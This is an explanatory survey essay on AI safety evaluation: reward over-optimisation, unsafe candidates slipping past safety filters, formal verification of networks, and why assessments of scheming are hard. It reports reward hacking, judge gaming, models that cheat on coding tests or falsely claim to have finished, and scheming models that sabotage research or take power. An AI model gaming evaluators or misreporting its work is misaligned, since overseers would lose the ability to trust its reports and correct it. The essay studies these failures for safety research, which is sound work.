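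Independent normal error can't explain the fall, because it implies that true quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a search can become harmful. A model gives a good answer 49% of the time (true quality 0.9, proxy score 0.62), a mediocre one 49% of the time (quality 0.6, score 0.48) and a bad one 2% of the time (quality 0.4, score 0.64). The bad answer scores highest because it has a superficial feature that raises its proxy score. In ordinary output, a higher score still usually means a better answer. If people sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score, its average quality rises from 0.74 with one answer to 0.84 with four. But it drops to 0.81 with ten and 0.47 with a hundred, because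 a sample of a hundred usually includes the bad answer.

Later work found the same pattern in more settings but also showed that it isn't universal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proved that for best-of-$n$ and similar methods, the curve of true reward has at most one turning point, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on how the proxy relates to true reward.

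Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. They think the most likely explanation for the 2022 curve is that error and quality were not independent, because independent errors with light tails should not cause over-optimisation.

The 2022 experiment leaves out two problems that matter for safety. It used a model as its gold standard, so it could not measure the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. The systems were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for systems that could.

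### A safety filter

A pass-or-fail safety test can be quite accurate and still pass many unsafe candidates. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, only 100 of which meet the safety target, and the test passes 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Then 95 safe candidates and 45 unsafe ones pass, so about 32% of the candidates that pass are unsafe.

That share depends heavily on how many candidates were safe. If 500 of the 1,000 had been safe, only 5% of those that passed would be unsafe. With 100 safe candidates, bringing the unsafe share down to 1% would require a test that passes only about one in 940 unsafe candidates.

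Now suppose people keep the best performer among the 140, as in constrained search, which looks for the best performer that passes the safety test. If performance is unrelated to safety, the winner has the same 32% chance of being unsafe. But unsafe shortcuts can raise performance. For instance, a coding agent that ignores permission checks may finish more tasks. Suppose performance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and unsafe candidates perform better by 1 on average. The best performer is then unsafe about 87% of the time. With 10,000 candidates in the same proportions, it is unsafe about 93% of the time, although the test's error rates haven't changed.

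Repeated attempts make it more likely that an unsafe design will pass. If people keep modifying a rejected unsafe design without fixing it, and each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one version passes exceeds one half after 14 tries.

### Remedies and their assumptions

People can improve the evaluator or search less hard against it. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats reward hacking in automated research as a property of the evaluator, and optimisation pressure as how aggressively the system searches.

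Averaging several evaluators helps if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If each of $J$ evaluators has error variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then the error in their mean score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

Averaging ten evaluators with independent errors would cut the error variance to a tenth. In the best-of-1,000 example, that raises the winner's true quality from 2.3 to 3.1. If the evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to 2.6, and adding more evaluators would hardly help. Independence also matters for the safety filter. A second test with the same error rates would reduce the unsafe share from 32% to about 2.4% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's, but would leave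 it at 32% if they were identical.

Looking for disagreement between evaluators won't uncover the mistakes they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that evaluators' scores can't identify shared errors without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions about the errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models made similar errors. Combinations worked better when the models differed from the start of training than when they differed only in the last stage. Even many evaluators are therefore a weak safeguard if they are of the same kind and trained on similar data.

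Hidden (held-out) tests correct well for luck. On a fresh test with independent error, the winner of the best-of-1,000 search would score 2.3 on average, which is its true quality, though the test wouldn't find a better candidate. An independent measure can also expose gaming. Wahi reports a case in which an AI judge approved 23.1% of a model's explanations before an automated change to the model's instructions and 80.0% after it. The change had made the model use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

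A hidden test only works if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the visible test. If people build both from the same kinds of cases, an unsafe design that passes one will probably pass the other. The hidden results must also stay out of the search. Developers who use hidden scores to choose between finalists, or revise a design each time it fails, have started optimising against the hidden test too. Afrin and Shihab can extend their guarantees to a search that uses earlier scores, but only if the evaluators' errors stay within the same bounds given the search's full history so far. They suggest using two outside measures that work differently, such as an exact verifier and a judge not used in the search.

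Retraining the evaluator on fresh human judgements also slows over-optimisation, though the gains shrink with each round, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

Developers often limit the search by penalising KL divergence from the original model. In the 2022 experiment this worked like stopping early, and the penalised model did no better at a given distance from the original. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much search is worthwhile. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-weight gold model, and searched up to 8,192 answers per question. The peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. That expression alone rises only about 40% when the data grow 500-fold. For the smallest proxies, the results were also consistent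 with growth as $\log M$, but clearly not with growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. In the accompanying theory, the useful number of candidates grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons, so a bigger search requires a proxy trained on more comparisons.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the idea of limiting optimisation to the intuition that reward hacks take more optimisation to find than good behaviour does. It predicts that the method would reduce performance significantly and calls it unlikely to be worthwhile. The intuition holds in the three-answer example, where the bad answer is rare. But Wahi notes that an exploit may lie close to where the search begins, so a small change is enough to reach it. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying very close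 to the original model and being no better than it.

Developers also have to know when to stop the search. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for choosing the number of candidates so that true reward is near its peak, but it needs some data on true reward. Such data are harder to get for safety than for performance, because developers would need to know how safe some of the candidates really are, including some as capable as those the search will produce.

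## Theory: whether safety can be written as a formal property and proved

A safety test that wrongly passes 5% of unsafe designs lets more of them through as a search produces more candidates. If people instead state a safety property mathematically, and a program correctly checks a proof of it for each design, a design that violates the property will fail no matter how many candidates the search has tried. But it is much easier to prove things about some systems than others, and many of the dangers people worry about are hard to state mathematically.

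### Proving a bound on a small network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. For a neural network, the property usually has the form "for every input in this range, the output stays within that limit". Testing can't prove such a claim, because the range contains far more inputs than anyone could try.

Consider a network with one input $x$, two hidden units and one output $y$. Each hidden unit applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

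$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 .$$

Suppose $x$ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the goal is to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method computes the range of possible values one layer at a time. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ must lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method doesn't account for both units depending on the same $x$, which means they can't both be 1.

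One repair splits the problem into cases. If $x$ is at least 0, then $h_2$ is 0 and $y$ is at most 1. If $x$ is below 0, then $h_1$ is 0 and $y$ is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof. The other repair bounds each unit with a straight line. Between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ never exceeds $(x+1)/2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ never exceeds $(1-x)/2$. The two lines add up to 1, which proves that $y$ is at most 1 without splitting into cases.

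In larger networks the lines give somewhat loose bounds, so verifiers use both repairs. They compute a bound, split the cases where it is too loose, and repeat. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools in this annual contest work this way.

Splitting makes verification slow. Each unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so $n$ such units give up to $2^n$ cases. The contest includes networks that generate collision-avoidance advice for pilots. Each has 300 units, which give up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, cases. Good bounds let a verifier skip nearly all of them, but no known method does this for every network.

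One of the contest's benchmarks shows why such a method is unlikely to exist. It encodes 3-SAT logic puzzles as networks. Solving one of these puzzles means deciding whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) for its variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". A unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network can represent the whole puzzle with one such unit per clause and two more units per variable to rule out values between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do.

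### What verifiers can handle

In the contest, each check consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier can report that the property holds, produce an input that violates it, or run out of time. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track. The people who proposed the benchmarks chose problems that verifiers had some chance of solving, so this is not a success rate for networks in general.

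| Networks in the 2026 contest | Weights | Typical property |
|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice meets stated rules for a range of positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Medium-sized image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes to the pixels |
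| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when chosen pixels change, in some cases only one |

Large language models often have hundreds of billions of weights. The number of weights is also a poor guide to how hard a proof is, since a proof about one changed pixel covers far fewer inputs than a proof about all 150,528 colour values in the image. The vision transformers are closely related to language models, but they had to be cut to two or three layers and label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

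A verifier can fail to reach an answer even on networks trained to be easy to verify. For one benchmark, Kaulen ran 60,000 checks on six such image classifiers with α,β-CROWN, allowing 1,000 seconds for each check. About 5% of the checks did not finish, and for one network 14% did not. That network labelled 85% of its test images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 60% of the images that the label was correct and would stay the same under tiny changes to the image.

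Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers counted at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample against eight of the 13 tools. Most verifiers use exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a borderline case can come out differently when the network runs. When a tool reports that a property holds, the contest does not require a proof that another program could check. The organisers call such proofs a longer-term goal.

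The field is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks, and a year later the competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. The coding agent Claude Code wrote most of the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 checks in the main track, and the organisers listed no errors for it. This is good evidence that AI agents can already do much of the engineering in verification. But Vibecheck's positive verdicts don't have to come with a separate proof, so anyone who relies on them has to trust a program that an AI wrote.

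### Finding a proof and checking one

Checking a formal proof is much easier than finding one, just as checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication while finding the factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check it line by line, however it was found. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of Metamath, a language for formal mathematics whose checker takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Finding a proof is hard because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length.

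Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that people could let an untrusted AI write a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, as long as people write the specification, with AI help, and the AI does not write the checker. The checker would then reject a wrong proof, however persuasive. For formal properties, this answers the critic of Leike's plan who worried that a search for proposals that look good would also find proposals that fool the reviewer.

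The search can still exploit gaps in the specification. If the specification requires only that a program never delete a user's files, a program that overwrites every file with zeros may satisfy it. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, that as proof search scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and that people need to examine these most carefully.

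Checking a proof is also fast only relative to the proof's length. A proof by cases about a network must list every case, so if the verifier needed a billion cases, the checker must read a billion. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, some true properties of networks have no short proof. Breaking a problem into parts can make a proof much easier to find, though someone first has to find parts that fit together. Tegmark and Omohundro note that searching for two proofs of length $n$ takes about $2^n + 2^n$ steps, while searching for one of length $2n$ takes $2^{2n}$. With $n = 20$, that is about two million steps instead of a trillion.

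Another way to shorten a proof is to find a certificate, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies the property. Suppose a controller halves an error $x$ at every step. The function $V(x) = x^2$ then falls to a quarter of its value each time, which proves that the error never grows without simulating future steps. For more complex systems, Ammann's programme would use AI to train networks that serve as $V$. Checking that $V$ always falls is then a network verification problem. In two 2026 benchmarks on control systems, the networks had from 275 to about 4,000 weights and at most six inputs.

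### Guaranteed safe AI

A property of a network's outputs isn't yet a property of what happens in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to connect the two with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
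- A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, as long as the world model is right.

Suppose a delivery robot moves at up to 1 metre per second and needs up to a second to stop. The world model allows people to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The specification requires that the robot never move while a person is within half a metre. A controller meets this specification if it brakes whenever someone comes within 3.5 metres and stays still until everyone is farther away. During the second of braking, the gap shrinks by at most 1 + 2 = 3 metres, so at least half a metre remains.

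The world model in this example allows for every movement people could make up to a certain speed, rather than predicting where anyone will walk, and the proof covers all of these movements. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour this way because they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from a black-box simulator to a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Verifiers range from ad hoc testing to a proved upper limit on the probability of failure. The guarantee can therefore be a probability, and the network that proposes actions can remain opaque if the verifier approves each action before it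 takes effect. They also propose a monitor that compares the world model with what happens, and a backup controller that takes over if the model turns out to be wrong.

Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware such as graphics processors, DNA synthesisers and drones to run only programs that carry a proof that they meet the hardware's safety rules. They expect that the powerful systems people deploy under this scheme will generally not be neural networks, because networks are too messy inside to verify. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would turn these into ordinary code with proofs.

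In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small success of this kind. An automated tool examined a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm it found. He and his colleagues then proved the code correct for all numbers. Testing a network on every pair of numbers below a thousand takes a million runs, and for 20-digit numbers it would take about $10^{40}$. Once people understand the algorithm, a short proof can replace all those runs. However, the proof covers only the extracted code, and to apply it to the network, someone would also have to prove that the two always agree. For addition, people can use the code instead of the network, but nobody has yet extracted code that does what a large language model does.

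Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable general AI. They argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it. This is correct in principle, but a computer with one gigabyte of memory has $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, and a safe system's shortest proof may be too long for anyone to write down. So the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a system is unsafe. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio of methods. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) also favours a portfolio in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but says many papers on formal verification claim substantially too much.

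### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. This seems at first to rule out formal proofs of safety.

Suppose a procedure could decide, for every program, whether it will ever send a launch command. For any program $P$, we can build a program $Q$ that runs $P$ silently and then sends the command. $Q$ sends it exactly when $P$ finishes. The procedure could therefore tell whether any given program ever finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

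The theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. People can still prove things about particular programs, and most useful programs are much more orderly than the worst case. They can also build a verifier that never wrongly approves a program but sometimes gives no answer. For a network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops, properties like the bound on $y$ are always decidable, and the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

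Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose that whoever builds a system should build the proof with it. Machines would refuse to run anything that arrived without a proof, so nobody would need to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. In the terms of constrained search, let $\varphi$ be the safety property and $\pi$ a proof that design $a$ has it. The problem becomes

$$\max_{(a,\,\pi)} P(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Check}(a, \pi, \varphi) = 1 .$$

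The goal is to find the best-performing design that has a valid proof of safety. The search rejects safe designs if it can't find a proof for them, and nobody knows how much performance a powerful system would lose as a result. If the best provable design is much weaker than the best unprovable one, developers will be tempted to drop the proof requirement.

Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, adds that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which puts them in the same complexity class as 3-SAT. This result and the 3-SAT benchmark both concern the worst case, and both are reasons to build systems that are easy to verify.

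### Objections to the proposal

Many safety properties can't be stated in terms of a network's inputs and outputs. One benchmark in the 2026 contest shows how much can be proved despite this. Part of it tests whether a chatbot recognises when a user is asking if it is a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units decides whether the sentence asks this. The designers generated rewordings of a question and drew the smallest box that contained all their number lists. The verifier then tries to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. A successful proof is exact, but it doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers or rewordings that fall outside the box. It also doesn't show that the chatbot will answer honestly.

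Harm is even harder to specify, because whether advice harms someone depends on who reads it and what they do next. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this, which is one reason they want a world model in which people could define harm by its effects. They also accept that "harm" is vague and that people will dispute borderline cases. Forbidding a chatbot from giving advice it believes is harmful would avoid some of the difficulty, but this requires a reliable way to read a network's beliefs, which is difficult for black-box models.

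They offer several partial answers. People can specify the whole system instead of its parts, so that a proof covers the distance a car keeps even if nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like. They can choose a rule that is stricter than necessary, like the robot's 3.5 metres, and accept a less useful system. Or they can train a network to recognise harm and use its output in the formal specification. The last option brings back the problem of over-optimisation, since the proof then covers only what the network classifies as harm.

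Another objection is that the world model will be incomplete. Before it had stopped, the delivery robot could collide with a cyclist travelling at 6 metres per second, or with someone who steps out of a doorway two metres ahead. The proof would still be correct, but its assumptions would be false. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that such proofs could apply to the real world because physics may be revised. This is a weak version of the objection, since present physics is extremely accurate at the scales that matter for AI systems. In a stronger version, Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very difficult for any software to get accurate enough models and data about the starting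 conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, noting that nobody can tell from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic to people.

Their main reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system proved safe within the model stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n .$$

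With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only about 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. The formula also requires a trustworthy value of $\epsilon$, which is hard to get for new situations. The method therefore suits short tasks in well-understood settings, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how long a system may run before someone verifies it again.

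They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This isn't convincing, because a plan requires knowing only one path that works, while a guarantee has to cover every path that leads to harm. Their better argument is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least lets others examine them.

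The remaining objection is that frontier models are far too large for verifiers to handle. The proposals avoid this by verifying something smaller, such as a single action or code that does a network's job. This works for a power-grid controller, whose actions are numbers with limits, but much less well for a general assistant, because each answer is a new action with its own consequences.

### Proof in practice

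The most direct test of the guaranteed-safe approach is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 under Dalrymple. Its original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a plan to give £18 million to a non-profit that would develop the necessary machine learning.

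ARIA cancelled that part shortly before applications closed. The programme's leaders said in an interview published by ARIA (2025) that they would probably have funded no one, because they now expected frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities without help. ARIA put the money into tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann, now the programme's director, writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in 2027.

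Finding proofs seems to be becoming less of an obstacle. Tegmark and Omohundro cite progress from 2020, when a language model proved 56.5% of the theorems in Metamath's library, to 2022, when another system proved 82.6%. AI could also help people write specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to find cases where two candidate specifications conflict, so that people can decide which is right. Ammann wants tools that show people hidden assumptions and counterexamples. These are still research aims, and they leave the final choice to people.

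Dalrymple has become less hopeful about timing. *World running out of time for AI safety* (Storyboard18, 2026) reports his view that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time, so the most realistic course is to control and limit the damage. Other funders are still interested in proof. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) reports that DARPA, the American defence research agency, has invited proposals for AI that combines machine learning with automated logical reasoning.

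### Which properties people can formalise now

The properties that people can state formally today concern definite events in systems with clear boundaries. People may still be unable to prove such a property for a large system.

| Property | Can people state it formally? | What a proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A collision-advice network follows a stated rule | Yes, and verifiers can prove such rules for networks of 300 units | Whether the rule covers every dangerous position |
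| Nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials | Yes, though proofs for whole operating systems have taken enormous effort | Stolen passwords and faults in the hardware |
| A DNA synthesiser refuses certain sequences | Yes, for sequences on a list | Whether a sequence missing from the list is dangerous |
| A robot keeps its distance from people | Yes, given a model of how people move | People who move in other ways, or whom the sensors miss |
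| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | Only with a disputed definition of harm and a very detailed world model | Most of what people wanted to know |
| A model has no intention to deceive its developers | No accepted definition exists | The whole question |

For the first four rows, people could write a specification and leave much of the remaining work to machines, so these are good targets for automated safety research. The proofs would also reduce the damage a badly behaved AI could do, since a system that can't break into a computer or order a pathogen has fewer ways to cause a catastrophe. However, they are proofs about the safeguards, and they hold whether or not the AI is aligned. The last two rows concern the AI's own conduct and motives, the central concern of alignment research. Developers currently have to assess these with benchmarks, or with human judgements based on many kinds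 of evidence.

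## Theory: why an overall judgement of safety is hard to specify

Before developers deploy a powerful new model, they have to estimate how likely it is to be dangerous. Each proof, benchmark or experiment covers only part of that question, so someone has to combine the results into an overall safety assessment.

A good assessment would be calibrated and would report a risk below some limit, such as 0.1%. That standard is easy to write down, but it is hard to find an evaluator that can score an assessment against it. People can check a weather forecaster's calibration because they see whether it rained on thousands of days, but developers release only a few major models a year. If the assessments reported a 1% risk each time and the true risk were 17%, ten models in a row would still turn out safe about 16% of the time. An unsafe model might also behave well for years, so a good record would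 be even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

### From fuzzy tasks to a false assessment

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could produce assessments that are convincing but badly wrong, even if no AI involved is trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which developers use today's AI agents, alongside human researchers, to study the next generation of agents. If the developers assess the risk as low enough, they deploy that generation and use it to help assess the one after, with agents doing more of the work each time. The developers hope that each increase in capability is small enough for the current agents to handle.

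The assessment estimates the probability that the new model isn't scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the new model will do safety research, the assessment must also estimate whether people can judge that research well enough to assess the model's successor.

This plan could fail because the first agents are already scheming and sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next model, in which case people at least know that they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues set these possibilities aside and look at errors that nobody notices. Their argument has five steps:

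1. Researchers have to study proxies for a model's safety and judge how much each result reveals about the model.
2. They then have to combine many such results, whose uncertainties overlap, into one probability.
3. Both are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Agents that learn from human feedback on such tasks will learn to make the errors that people miss.
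4. These errors carry over into the assessment. It can also be wrong when every study in it is right, if someone combines the studies badly.
5. In most fields, later experiments would expose the mistake. In this one, developers may discover it only after they have deployed a scheming model.

The argument depends most on its third step, and the support for that step comes largely from the history of science. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 changed their minds. Physicists could correct the error because they could test their ideas, and Bowkis and colleagues note that such correction works less well in psychology, where testing is harder. We can conclude from this example that a whole field can be wrong for decades, but we can't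 infer how often alignment researchers are wrong.

Work that looks well specified also requires fuzzy judgements. An agent that searches for ways to make a model misbehave has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret ambiguous transcripts and what to report. Agents may later invent the measures of alignment too, and a flaw in a measure would affect all the research that uses it as an optimisation target.

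Current models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These failures are easy to catch because anyone can check whether the code works, but similar failures would be much harder to catch in a paper about what an experiment implies.

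### Why AI errors may be harder to find

Human researchers make mistakes too, so the case against automation needs a reason to think AI mistakes are worse. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons. The main one is that developers train agents to produce work that reviewers approve of.

Suppose that out of 1,000 papers, 200 contain an obvious error and another 20 contain a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so 38 flawed papers get through. If training then removes 95% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, only 19 flawed papers get through. Of these, 18 contain subtle errors, which reviewers are bad at catching, but the total is half what it was.

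Training does harm when it makes subtle errors more common, which can happen if a hidden flaw makes a result look stronger. Honest studies are often inconclusive, and reviewers may prefer a study that reaches a clear answer through a mistake they can't see. If subtle errors triple to 60, 55 flawed papers get through. But the number that reviewers reject has fallen from 182 to 15, so the research appears to have improved enormously.

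Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Reviewers can learn to check file names, which makes this problem less serious. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues that people don't notice, and few reviewers would think to look for that kind of leak.

Scale and difficulty also make an overall judgement of safety hard to specify. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Agents can write more papers than people have time to read carefully, and a larger body of research has more hidden connections between its parts. Finally, aligning a system much more capable than people might depend on arguments that people can't follow, in which case more time for review wouldn't help.

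### Ten studies with a shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Together the papers look reassuring, but all ten may assume the same wrong theory of how models behave. Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers, but a simple invented case shows how large the effect of a shared error can be.

Suppose a safe model always passes each of ten studies and a scheming model passes each one half the time. Before the studies, the developers think scheming and safety equally likely. The model passes all ten. If the studies are independent, a scheming model would do this with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so by Bayes' rule

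$$\Pr(\text{scheming} \mid \text{ten passes}) = \frac{1/1024}{1 + 1/1024} \approx 0.1\%.$$

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false, and that if it is false, every model passes. For example, the studies might all assume that the model can't tell it is being watched. A scheming model then passes all ten with probability

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times \frac{1}{1024} \approx 0.201,$$

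and the chance that the model is scheming is $0.201/1.201$, or about 17%. An assessment that treats the studies as independent understates the risk by a factor of about 170, although nobody has made a mistake in any of the ten.

| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
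| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | practically zero | 17% |

After the first few studies, further ones of the same kind barely reduce the risk. Even infinitely many would leave it at $0.2/1.2$, or 16.7%. This matters a great deal for automation, because agents are best at producing more studies of the same kind.

Varying the studies' assumptions helps much more. If five of the ten studies rest on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption independently has a 20% chance of being false, the risk falls to about 4.8%. If each study rests on a different assumption, the risk falls to 0.6%.

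The result also depends heavily on the 20%. If the shared assumption had only a 2% chance of being false, the risk would be about 2%. None of the ten experiments can measure this probability, so somebody has to notice the assumption and then judge how likely it is to be false. Some links between papers are easy to spot, such as a shared technique for examining a network's internals. Others won't show up when people compare papers in pairs. (If you toss two fair coins, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third.) The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every study that depends on models being unable to do so will fail at once.

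Researchers could rely on a few key papers instead, but then they have to trust whoever picks them, which may be an agent. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that agents could periodically write a small set of new papers that capture the findings of a large body of research, which people could then read carefully. A separate agent would try to predict the conclusions of the full body from the small set, and the score would be how well it succeeds. However, this score depends on matching the original conclusions, whether or not they are true, so an error shared across the original research would carry over into the new papers.

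### Claims that are unsafe to verify

None of this would matter much if a single test could settle whether an AI system is safe. Developers can settle most capability claims by giving the model real work and seeing how well it does. Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a fairly smooth range of tests for economically useful AI. The more direct tests carry more financial and legal risk, but even an irresponsible company could probably fail several times and learn from the failures.

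The decisive test of whether a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) will try to take power is to deploy it, which could itself cause the catastrophe. Griffin calls tasks like this "unsafe to verify". Rare or slow feedback is also a problem, but Griffin thinks it affects capability research about as much. Capability research can be dangerous too, since it might produce a misaligned system, but the danger doesn't come from collecting the feedback.

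Engineers certify some things they can't fully test. They can judge a reactor design safe without causing a meltdown because they can test components separately and use well-established physics to predict how the whole will behave. *AI Safety Isn’t So Unique* argues that safety research is not drastically different from other research, but grants that it is harder to verify. The comparison with engineering is only partly fair, because nobody has an equally reliable theory of how a neural network will behave in situations unlike those it was trained and tested in.

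According to Griffin, a lot therefore depends on whether researchers can find alignment tasks with feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct. If they can't, automated alignment research could fall behind capability research even if the alignment problem is solvable.

### Judging the research and judging the researcher

When people can't test a claim, they often consider where it came from. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) separates output-focused evaluation, which examines the work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whoever or whatever produced it. A physicist can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by checking its claims. Someone who knows no physics can ask about the authors' reputations and whether other experts reviewed the book.

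In practice people mix the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because few people could invent such a story. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence. A manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that an employee hides on purpose, so it is adequate only if the manager has good reason to trust the employee. Researchers usually have evidence that they can trust their colleagues. They have much less evidence that they can trust AI agents, so they need to examine the agents' work more closely.

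Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that capability research has evaluation problems too. Models already cheat on the coding tasks this research depends on, and a model that flatters its developers about their plan for building general AI may lead them into a failed project. The same problems arise in biology, product design and business strategy. Companies will therefore spend heavily on solving them, and the solutions may also help with alignment.

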